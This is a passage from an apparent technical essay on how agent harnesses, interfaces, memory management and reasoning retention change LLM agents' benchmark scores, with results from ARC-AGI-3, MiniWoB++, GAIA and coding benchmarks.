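The comparison with people also has limits. The people used a separate interface built for the study, while the models read the text of the web pages without images. People want different things, so their preferences can cancel out in an average of 30 people. The models' behaviour also depended on their instructions. When the prompt said the user did not trust experts, the effect of expert recommendations almost disappeared.

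*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same group that used a game instead of a shop. Players chose among baskets containing hidden numbers of prizes, and could spend points to see part of a basket's contents first. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as a default, which the player could accept or decline. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini chose it essentially every time it was offered, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at about 90%.

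When the game suggested a random basket at the start of a round, people took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. The pattern was less uniform when the suggestion came after the player had chosen. People accepted it 34% of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted it only 13% of the time and o3-Mini only 15%.

Following a nudge could help, because the default was the basket with the most prizes, which is often a good choice. GPT-4o Mini earned about 143 points without the default, less than the 150 expected from random choices, and about 180 with it. People improved from 161 to 175. An evaluator who saw only the rounds with a default would conclude that GPT-4o Mini was at least as good at the game as people, even though it had mostly accepted the default.

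### Diagnosis by substitution

These experiments share a method that also works for finding the cause of a low score. The evaluator keeps the task fixed, replaces one part of the presentation and sees which errors disappear. In the maze, four replacements would separate the possible faults:

| Replacement | Errors that should disappear |
|---|---|
| An exact text grid instead of a picture | Misread walls and positions |
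| A numbered list of moves instead of a free reply | Badly written commands |
| A person who enters the intended move | Parsing errors |
| A statement of the rules | Errors from not having discovered the rules |

If the agent still fails with all four replacements, poor planning is the most likely explanation. Some benchmarks make the first replacement easy. For example, *MobiBench* (2025) stores phone screens both as images and as structured text.

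One fault can limit the gain from fixing another. Suppose an agent reads a maze correctly 60% of the time, finds a route 90% of the time after a correct reading, and writes a valid command 50% of the time. If these are independent, it succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 27%, of its attempts. Perfect reading would raise this to 45% and perfect commands to 54%, gains of 18 and 27 points. Fixing both would raise it to 90%, a gain of 63 points. Evaluators should therefore test fixes together as well as separately, because a small gain from one fix does not prove that the fault is minor.

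A replacement must also keep the rest of the task equally difficult. Banwait's briefing did not, because it supplied the rules along with the description of the screen. In their position paper on behavioural tests, Cherep and colleagues cite research in which even switching between two apparently equivalent versions of a task changed both the scores and the ranking of standard learning algorithms.

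### When the presentation is part of the ability

Substitution assumes that the presentation is separate from the ability the evaluator wants to measure, which is not true in a test of vision. If someone reads an eye chart aloud to the patient, the patient will name every letter correctly, and the optician will learn nothing about the patient's eyes.

The claim a score has to support determines what counts as part of the ability being tested. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses only screenshots in its main test, to match what a human user perceives, and keeps accessibility trees for debugging and additional experiments. Using only screenshots suits a claim about using software as people do. For a claim about whether an agent can get office work done, the accessibility tree is a legitimate aid if the agent will have it in practice.

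Some tests restrict what an agent can see or do to match how the person it is helping uses a computer. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) includes an agent that uses only the keyboard to operate a computer for a blind user, and another that works on a display enlarged to 150%, where the button it needs may be off the screen. Giving the second agent a full view of the display would remove part of the problem. The keyboard agent still receives screenshots, so its score would be some evidence of how well it works without a mouse, but little evidence of how it would perform without sight.

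People playing ARC-AGI-3 see coloured pictures. Giving a model a picture instead of 4,096 numbers makes its test more like the one people take, while giving it a list of objects and reachable places spares it from identifying them itself, as people must. A high score with such a list is good evidence about the whole system, including the software that wrote the list, but weaker evidence that the model can make sense of an unfamiliar game.

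## What the agent remembers and how long it has

The interface also determines how long information stays available to the agent and how long the agent has to act on it. For a language model, this depends mostly on what the harness keeps from one call to the next.

### Display time and working time

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish two time settings. Display time, which they call exposition time, is how long the agent can perceive information before the interface removes it. Working time is how long the agent has to answer a question or choose an action. Even a test of adding two small numbers needs both settings, because the evaluator must decide how long to show the numbers and how long to wait for an answer.

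A poor choice of either can hide an ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Ayumu, a chimpanzee who could note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many people struggle to locate even one number in that time. An evaluator who showed people the numbers so briefly would learn little about how many positions they can remember, because most would barely have seen the numbers.

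Sometimes speed is part of what a test is meant to measure, as with reaction time. But to test whether an agent can sort a list at all, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend looking for the display and working times at which it does best. The anytime test adjusts working time but not display time.

### Memory in a harness

At each step, a language model can use only what the harness has put in its context window. A picture of a maze, for example, stays available until the harness stops sending it, so display time is better counted in turns than in seconds.

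Harnesses have several ways to shorten a history that has grown too long. Truncation drops the oldest messages. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) defines it as keeping the longest run of recent entries that fits. Compaction replaces older messages with a summary and keeps the latest ones in full. Folding replaces each earlier attempt with a short digest but lets the agent reopen selected attempts. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), summarising is the default in commercial programming harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

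Suppose a harness keeps only the ten most recent maze grids, and the agent finds a dead end on turn 3. By turn 14, truncation has removed that grid, and the agent may walk into the dead end again. Compaction could prevent this, but only if the summary mentions that the left corridor is a dead end.

Many models also write private reasoning before they reply. Unless the harness sends this text back on later turns (retained reasoning), the model sees what it did earlier but not why. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI recommends carrying old reasoning forward, Anthropic's servers strip it from old turns, and DeepSeek advises developers to discard it.

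The closest equivalent of working time is the token budget, which limits how much the model can write before it has to answer. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which influences how much they write. A tight budget can end a test for reasons unrelated to the task. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, describes a harness that required Gemini 3.8 Flash to summarise its history within 8,192 tokens. The model sometimes used the whole budget on reasoning and returned an empty summary. Three runs each ended because the model did this four times in a row.

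### When forgetting lowers the score

Lencevicius also tested when truncation affects success. In each episode, the agent saw a fact, carried out routine steps, and then had to choose that fact from ten options. The truncated history held 24,000 tokens, too few to include the fact. In some episodes, the agent could use a step to look the fact up again. The table gives the number of correct answers in 200 episodes.

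| | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no lookup | 200 | 200 |
| Full history, lookup available | 200 | 198 |
| Truncated history, no lookup | 15 | 0 |
| Truncated history, lookup available | 200 | 200 |

When the harness removed the fact, Luna mostly guessed and did about as well as chance, while Haiku never chose an option. Both models recovered completely when they could look the fact up. An evaluator who tested truncation only on tasks that allow such lookups would conclude that it was harmless.

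However, with truncation, Luna used 31% more tokens on the final question and the lookups. Whole episodes used fewer tokens than with the full history but cost between 2.9 and 4 times as much, because providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and truncation keeps changing the beginning.

Lencevicius then added a sentence inviting Luna to include in its reply anything it wanted to carry forward. Luna's success without lookup rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of episodes, but it answered correctly in all of those, and guessing can account for the other correct answers. Luna's remaining weakness was therefore in deciding what to write down.

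In ARC-AGI-3, much of what an agent needs to know is how the game works, which it must infer because no screen displays it. An agent that forgets what a key does can press it again, but the extra action lowers its score.

### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark's semi-private set, whose games ARC Prize does not publish but does send to outside companies' models. OpenAI examined records of play and changed the harness in two steps:

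1. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes that accompanied them, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI switched to its Responses API, a service for developers that can retain reasoning between turns. Sol then spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.
2. The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for about 42 full screens. OpenAI replaced this truncation with compaction.

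On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many tokens. Sol had probably used much of its earlier output to work out the game again.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, because it develops the model and sells the API, and its post ends by recommending both settings to developers and evaluators. It tested only one model and reported scores only for the two changes together. It also changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers these limits similar because most of the text is grids, in which each character takes about one token. In ordinary prose a token usually covers several characters, so the new limit leaves somewhat more room for notes and reasoning.

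The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just achieved. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified score, so it comes from the semi-private set. The comparison therefore mixes two sets of games as well as two harnesses. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose API settings as fair if evaluators report them and the cost.

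### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness carries forward the model's visible replies, including any notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning and uses compaction.

The table gives the costs to the nearest hundred dollars.

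| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

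Astra's highest and lowest scores differ by 45.2 points with the Standard harness and by 3.2 points with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator would conclude from the Standard results alone that reasoning effort largely determines how well Astra plays, and from the Provider Adapter results alone that it hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

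However, scores close to 100% leave little room for effort to make a difference. The points that Astra lost with the Provider Adapter fell by more than half, from 3.3 with no effort to 1.4 with maximum effort. On harder games, the same improvement in play might produce a much larger gap in scores. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize also uses single runs without averaging, so chance could explain why Astra did slightly better at high effort than at maximum effort.

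The cheapest Standard run cost more than the most expensive run with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, the cost fell with each increase in effort, perhaps because a model that thinks more per turn needs fewer turns. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. This comparison covers the public and semi-private games at all levels of effort.

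Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize does not explain why. Without private reasoning, Astra may have reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have reasoned briefly in private and lost the result after each action. Comparing the length and content of the visible replies at the two settings would test this.

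The bottom row also complicates OpenAI's explanation of why its settings help. If Astra wrote no private reasoning at the setting in that row, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, yet Astra scored 61.5 points more with it than with the Standard harness. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, would have to explain the gap.

### Separating notes, summaries and reasoning

Lencevicius tried to measure these components separately by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games with four harnesses. The one closest to ARC Prize's Standard harness invites the model to take notes, while the Provider Adapter does not.

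| Harness | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | Discarded | 9.2% |
| Summaries and notes | Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1% |
| Summaries only | Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3% |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Retained | 71.8% |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, without any retained reasoning. Retained reasoning appears less valuable when the comparison harness includes notes. The Provider Adapter scored 36 points more than the harness with summaries only, but 9 points more than the one with summaries and notes. Notes may partly substitute for retained reasoning, since either can carry a conclusion into the next turn.

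These figures are fragile because Lencevicius chose games on which the Provider Adapter was known to do much better, and counted only one run per harness on each game. Two Standard runs of the same game scored 58% and 18%. The summaries-only average includes a run that replaced a much higher-scoring one, which had ended early because of empty summaries. Counting the earlier run would raise that average to 49.7%. Summaries probably matter a great deal on these games, but the experiment does not settle how much retained reasoning adds.

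Memory also affected how much working time the model needed. The typical call took 51 to 176 seconds with the Standard harness, depending on the run, and 9 to 32 seconds with the Provider Adapter. The games are turn-based and don't advance until the agent acts, but the time it spends on each call counts towards the benchmark's 12-hour limit, which two of the four Standard runs reached.

### When earlier reasoning is useful

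Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, kept the full record of events visible, so that removing the agent's old reasoning removed no evidence. The agent had to archive files without touching locked ones. Occasionally a message showed that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from earlier events.

When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. Reasoning before each action cut this to about 2%, whether or not the harness kept the reasoning from earlier turns. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

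Mouseli and Moayedi also took 400 saved decisions and had the model complete each one with and without old reasoning in its history. Restoring the old reasoning reduced violations from 21 to 5 when the model did no new reasoning, and from 2 to 0 when it did. Earlier reasoning can therefore partly replace reasoning at the moment of action, which would help explain why effort had so little effect on Astra in the Provider Adapter at the levels where it had reasoning to retain.

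Old conclusions can also mislead an agent. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. When the model acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times if it could see its notes and 10 times if it could not. When it could see its notes and reasoned before acting, it still moved the file 21 times, so reasoning did not reliably correct an outdated note.

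The effect of keeping earlier reasoning also varies between models. Li, Jia and colleagues deleted reasoning from earlier turns while eight open models worked through tasks with several rounds of tool use, but kept the actions and their results. The effect of deletion ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, and model size did not explain the variation. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found a benefit of only 2% to 5% from keeping reasoning on the multi-turn tasks of the same benchmark. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results in three of four kinds of conversation. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model always performs best when its earlier reasoning is kept. Li, Jia and colleagues suggest testing each new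 model once with the reasoning kept and once with it deleted.

### When managing memory is part of the ability

A memory limit that deletes information an agent needs gets in the way of measuring whether the agent can solve a problem, but it is part of the test when the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can choose what to keep. Luna was right every time with the full history, so its 28.5% with notes understates its ability to answer the question. That score is still reasonable evidence of how well Luna takes notes when it doesn't know what it will need.

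ARC Prize treats managing memory as part of the ability that its Standard harness tests. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must decide what to preserve. ARC Prize believes an artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. Models may well differ in this skill. Astra developed a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves, and ARC Prize found its notes more precise and denser than those of other models.

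This argument is stronger if the agent knows what it will lose. The Standard harness invites the model to include any context it wants to carry forward, but the invitation includes no warning that the model's private reasoning will disappear after the action. A model that expects to remember its reasoning has less reason to copy it into a note, so a low score could reflect a wrong assumption about the harness as much as poor judgement about what to keep.

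People who play ARC-AGI-3 remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, but ARC Prize gave its human testers no scratch pad. The Standard harness erases the model's private thoughts but lets it write notes. Discarding the reasoning therefore looks like an obstacle to comparing how people and models learn an unfamiliar game. It is one of the test's conditions, however, if the claim is about how well a model works with a minimal interface.

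A control can show whether memory caused a failure. Lencevicius repeated the needed fact just before the question, and Luna then answered correctly every time. If an agent still fails with the reminder, memory is not the only problem. Evaluators can check working time similarly, by giving the agent more tokens or a longer time limit and seeing whether the result changes.

Some harnesses move most of the memory out of the model's context. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 on 25 games, the size of the public set. The harness writes every board to a log file, which the agent searches with shell commands and Python scripts. The developers reported the score themselves and mention no verification by ARC Prize. The verified 30.16% for Opus 5 comes from different games, so the gap between the two scores does not measure how much the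 log helped. The agent could also run code to analyse the games and test its plans, so even a comparison on the same games would be a poor test of memory alone.

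## Why a trained model does better on a familiar interface

A model can score higher with one harness than with another because that harness offers better information or more useful actions, or because the model learned to use a similar harness in training. Comparing the harnesses with a single model doesn't show which explanation is right. Mu and colleagues separate the two explanations by calculating the best result any policy could achieve through an interface, and how far a particular model falls short of it.

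### Return, ceiling and mismatch

A model and its interface together determine how likely the agent is to take each action, as the maze example showed. The agent's policy, Π_θ,I(a | s), gives the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s through interface I. Changing the interface can change the policy even if the weights stay the same.

Mu and colleagues evaluate a policy by its regularised return, J:

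J = E[ Σ γ^t · ( r_t − τ · ln( Π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) ) ], summed over the decisions t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

In the main experiments, the reward r_t is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The discount γ is 0.95, so success on the first decision is worth 1 and success on the fifth is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The other term is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before this training. The penalty is scaled by τ, which is 0.1. If the original model would choose an action with probability 0.1 and the trained model chooses it with probability 0.9, the penalty for taking that action is 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22.

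The success rate measures neither the number of decisions nor the distance from the original model. An agent that completes 85% of its tasks can therefore have a return of 0.42, and the return can be negative if the penalties exceed the discounted rewards.

The ceiling, C, is the return of the optimal policy for an interface. The mismatch, M, is the return that a particular model loses by acting differently from that policy:

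J(θ, I) = C(I) − M(θ, I).

This would be true by definition if M were just the difference between the other two. The equation is useful because M can also be calculated from the model's decisions:

M(θ, I) = τ/(1 − γ) · E[ KL( Π_θ,I ‖ Π*_I ) ].

Π*_I is the optimal policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The average gives more weight to states the model reaches often, so a mistake there counts more than one in a state it rarely visits. The result comes from earlier work on regularised decision problems, and Mu and colleagues apply it to harnesses.

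Training under a fixed harness can change only the mismatch, while a new harness can also change the ceiling. Mu and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice between two actions. Suppose two buttons give rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy presses each half the time, and τ is 0.5. The optimal policy presses the first button 88% of the time and has a return of 0.72. A new interface then changes the rewards to 0 and 2. The ceiling rises to 1.66, but if the model keeps pressing the first button 88% of the time, its return falls to 0.07.

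### Six harnesses for small web tasks

To calculate these quantities exactly, Mu and colleagues used three families of tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web pages for testing agents. In the first, the agent ticks the checkboxes with the requested labels and submits the form. The second is the same, except that the labels are synonyms of the requested words. In the third, the agent clicks five numbered tiles in ascending order, and the remaining numbers disappear after the first click. The agent can make at most ten decisions, and the tasks are small enough for a computer to list every state the agent can reach and work out the optimal policy.

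The model was Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Its prompt listed every possible action with a one-letter code, which let the researchers read the probability of each action directly from the model. They compared six harnesses:

| Harness | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Direct | Make one click or submit the form in each decision |
| Batched clicks | Also make two clicks in one decision |
| Automatic check | Act as in the direct harness, while a program may block a wrong submission or tile click |
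| Verification tool | Also ask a program to check an action first |
| Reviewer tool | Also ask another language model to check an action first |
| Extra instructions | Act as in the direct harness, with more guidance in the prompt |

A separate copy of the model was trained under each of six harnesses, with 1,024 updates of four tasks each, and every copy was then tested under all six on 576 other tasks. Training brought each copy's preferences among actions closer to the optimum for its own harness, reducing the error by 69% to 90%. Under every harness, the copy trained under it was closer to the optimum than the other five.

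### Reversing the order of the fields

The direct harness sends the model an observation made up of labelled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. When Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields without changing their contents, the success rate of the copy trained with this harness fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the best action in every state stayed the same.

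They also tried listing the actions in a different format and reassigning the letter codes. In the table, "changed choices" is the share of states in which the model's most probable action differed from its original one.

| Presentation | Changed choices | Return | Mismatch | Ceiling (return + mismatch) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.423 | 0.015 | 0.438 | 85.0% |
| Reversed fields | 52.0% | −0.046 | 0.484 | 0.438 | 19.2% |
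| Actions as a list | 9.2% | 0.415 | 0.023 | 0.438 | 86.0% |
| Codes shifted by one | 27.7% | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.437 | 57.1% |
| Codes reversed | 30.0% | 0.308 | 0.130 | 0.438 | 68.2% |
| Codes shuffled | 25.3% | 0.328 | 0.110 | 0.438 | 67.6% |

The ceiling is the same in every row, apart from rounding, so mismatch accounts for the whole loss of return. Return and mismatch add up to 0.438 with both the original fields (0.423 + 0.015) and the reversed fields (−0.046 + 0.484). With the list format, the model completed slightly more tasks but had a slightly lower return, which shows that success and return can move in opposite directions.

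The ceiling stayed constant partly because the researchers used the original model's probabilities for the original layout as the reference policy in all six rows. If they had measured the reference separately for each layout, the penalties would have changed, and the ceiling could have changed too.

This experiment tested only the trained copy, so it doesn't show whether training made the model more sensitive to the layout. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence that training can have this effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a simple harness, then substantially changed its tool definitions. The trained model scored 2.7, 10.8 points below the same model without this training. Training with a more carefully designed harness reduced the drop. Mu and colleagues also cite a study of computer-using agents in which adding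 accessibility data and letting agents select items by identifier raised GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of a fine-tuned Qwen model.

### Batched clicks and further training

The best possible performance is slightly higher with batched clicks than with the direct harness, because an agent that makes two clicks at once needs fewer decisions. When Mu and colleagues moved the model trained with the direct harness to the batched-click harness, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 72.9%. They then trained two copies of the model for another 1,024 updates each, one with the direct harness and the other with batched clicks.

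| Model | Tested with | Ceiling | Mismatch | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | Direct | 0.438 | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Before further training | Batched clicks | 0.450 | 0.137 | 0.313 | 72.9% |
| More training with direct | Direct | 0.438 | 0.015 | 0.423 | 83.4% |
| More training with batched clicks | Batched clicks | 0.450 | 0.019 | 0.431 | 88.2% |
| More training with batched clicks | Direct | 0.438 | 0.051 | 0.386 | 78.3% |

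Switching from the direct harness to the one with batched clicks raised the ceiling by 0.012 but raised the mismatch by 0.123, so the model did worse. Further training removed most of the added mismatch, and the harness that had first lowered the score produced the best agent. The last row shows that as the model adapted to batched clicks, it became worse at using the direct harness.

Mu and colleagues calculate in advance how much mismatch an adapted model can keep and still beat the original. The limit is the new ceiling minus the original return, which is 0.450 − 0.423 = 0.027. The adapted model's remaining mismatch was 0.019, so its return rose by only 0.008 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.014). The interval covers variation between tasks but not between training runs, and they trained each copy only once.

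There are 30 possible moves from one of the six harnesses to another. The model did worse immediately after 22 of them. In 13 of these 22, the ceiling on the new harness was no higher than the model's original return, so no amount of training could have produced a gain. The researchers trained the model further in the other nine cases. Its return ended higher than before the move in all seven cases where the new harness had a higher ceiling, but not in the two where the ceiling was lower.

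The immediate loss did not reliably predict the final result. Moving from the direct harness to the one with extra instructions and moving from the reviewer tool to the verification tool each reduced the return by 0.004 at first. After training, the return was 0.085 above its original level in the first case and 0.001 below it in the second. This matters for automated searches for better harnesses, which usually test each candidate with an unchanged model. A higher return did not always mean more completed tasks. In one of the seven successful moves, the return rose by 0.045 but the success rate fell by half a percentage point.

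Before the further training, the researchers recorded a predicted gain for eight of the nine moves. They got the direction right all eight times. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.95, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. The immediate change in return had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the actual gains. However, each prediction required the exact ceiling and a model already trained with the new harness. Few developers will know the exact ceiling, and those who already have such a model could simply test it.

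The ceiling depends on the reference model as well as the harness. Adding instructions gave the agent no new actions, but it changed how the original model behaved, which changed the penalties and raised the ceiling.

### Estimating ceiling and mismatch for coding agents

Coding agents can write any command, so nobody can list all their options and calculate the optimal policy. Mu and colleagues instead used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a substitute for the optimal policy. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, without further training, on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 39 command-line tasks, and ran the full set three times with each of five harnesses.

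For three of the tasks, they recorded the situation before every decision. They repeatedly sampled what Luna and Qwen would each do next and sorted the answers into 13 categories, such as inspecting files, changing them or planning. They estimated the ceiling from Luna's own attempts, and the mismatch from how far Qwen's choices differed from Luna's.

| Harness | Estimated ceiling | Estimated mismatch | Difference | Accuracy on all 39 tasks | Decisions per attempt |
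|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1% | 4.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7% | 8.6 |
| Pi | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3% | 6.6 |
| DeepAgents | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9% | 14.2 |

The difference between the two estimates ranks the five harnesses in the same order as their accuracy, which neither estimate does alone. Terminus-2 had only the third-highest ceiling but came first because Qwen used it well. DeepAgents had about the same mismatch per decision as Terminus-2, but Qwen made nearly three times as many decisions with it, so the total loss was larger.

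The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the top two harnesses differ by only 0.001 in the estimate, and their accuracies varied enough between runs that their true order is uncertain. The estimates also can't be right as absolute values. The researchers used Qwen itself as the reference here and applied no discount, so the true difference should equal Qwen's success rate, which can't be a negative number such as −0.168. Luna may be far from optimal, and the categories ignore details such as which file a model changes. The method might help to rank harnesses, but one model and three tasks are not enough to establish that.

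### Three harnesses and five models on GAIA

Testing several models with the same harnesses provides evidence about mismatch even when nobody knows the ceiling. If two models share an objective and reference policy, a new harness changes the ceiling equally for both. If one model then improves while the other gets worse, the change in the ceiling can't explain both results.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran such a comparison on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring steps such as searching the web and reading files. Of these questions, 53 were at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. Five models each attempted every question three times with each of three harnesses. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, carries out the plan and reviews the result in separate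 roles. In planner-then-executor, it writes a complete plan without tools and then follows it. Starace preregistered the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

A software fault ended 314 attempts by the three Claude models, all of which used one of the two planning harnesses. The table shows Level 2 accuracy without these attempts. The last column shows how large the gap becomes if they count as failures.

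| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap (points) | Gap with faults as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap within one model, 28 points for Opus, falls to 14 points if the interrupted attempts count as failures. Leaving them out is fair if the models would have done about as well on them as on the rest. But the 28-point gap would be misleading if the fault that interrupted them mostly affected difficult questions.

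The 28 points also reflect differences in tools, not just in how each harness organises the work. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and acknowledges the difference.

The two planning harnesses did have the same tools, so comparing them gives better evidence that the effect depends on the model. Switching from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's accuracy by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11, while Opus hardly changed. The harness's effect also differed clearly between models in a statistical test. Familiarity from training may not be the cause, though. A weaker model may write plans too poor to follow, and Starace did not know which harnesses the developers had used in training.

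### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Starace had predicted that the harness would matter less for more capable models. This held at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus without the interrupted attempts. It held only partly at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all five models, but GPT-5.5, the most accurate model with ReAct, had the smallest.

The difficulty of the questions may explain some of this. Opus answered more than 80% of the Level 1 questions correctly with every harness, which left little room for one harness to do better than another. At Level 2, a poor harness could lower its score more. Starace mentions this explanation but could not test it.

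Other studies found different patterns. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher average scores varied less across seven harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). This result depends on giving partial credit. GPT Sol had the highest average score and that score varied little, but the share of tasks for which it earned full credit still differed by 9 percentage points between harnesses. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found no consistent trend in 432 runs. The leading chat model it tested did better with a light harness, while the leading reasoning model did better with a strict one.

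Researchers also disagree about how much harnesses matter compared with models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which one model's scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models using one harness differed by 16.8 points. Twelve scores usually cover a wider range than five, so this comparison exaggerates the contrast.

Averages can also hide large effects on individual models. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules in each of five harnesses, with 156 cases per combination. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed by only 4.8 points. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. The harness had no detectable effect on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The evidence that the effect differed between models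 was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

On the safety tests in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the gap between the best and worst of four setups averaged 27.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 6.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Starace describes the study's overall effect as small once the test format is held constant. The large gaps for some models may therefore partly reflect differences in how the setups presented the questions.

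### A developer's own harness

If familiarity were decisive, a model might be expected to do best with its own developer's harness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Finding the Right Fit* by running Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They also ran both models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with each of four other harnesses: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen. The three benchmarks covered general command-line work (TUA-Bench, 120 tasks), professional work (ALE-CLI, 99 tasks) and hard technical tasks (Terminal-Bench 4, 63 tasks), giving 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

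| Model and benchmark | Developer's own harness | Best other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) |
| Claude Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 53.1 (OpenHands) |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 (OpenHands) |
| GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) |
| GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 58.5 (Pi) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 60.3 (Pi) |

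Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two benchmarks, while Codex was never GPT's best. This doesn't contradict Mu and colleagues, because a more capable harness can give a better result even if the model uses it less well, and a developer may train a model with many harnesses besides the one it sells. Some of the differences are very small. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT solved 38 tasks with Pi and 35 with Codex, and the researchers counted only one run of each task.

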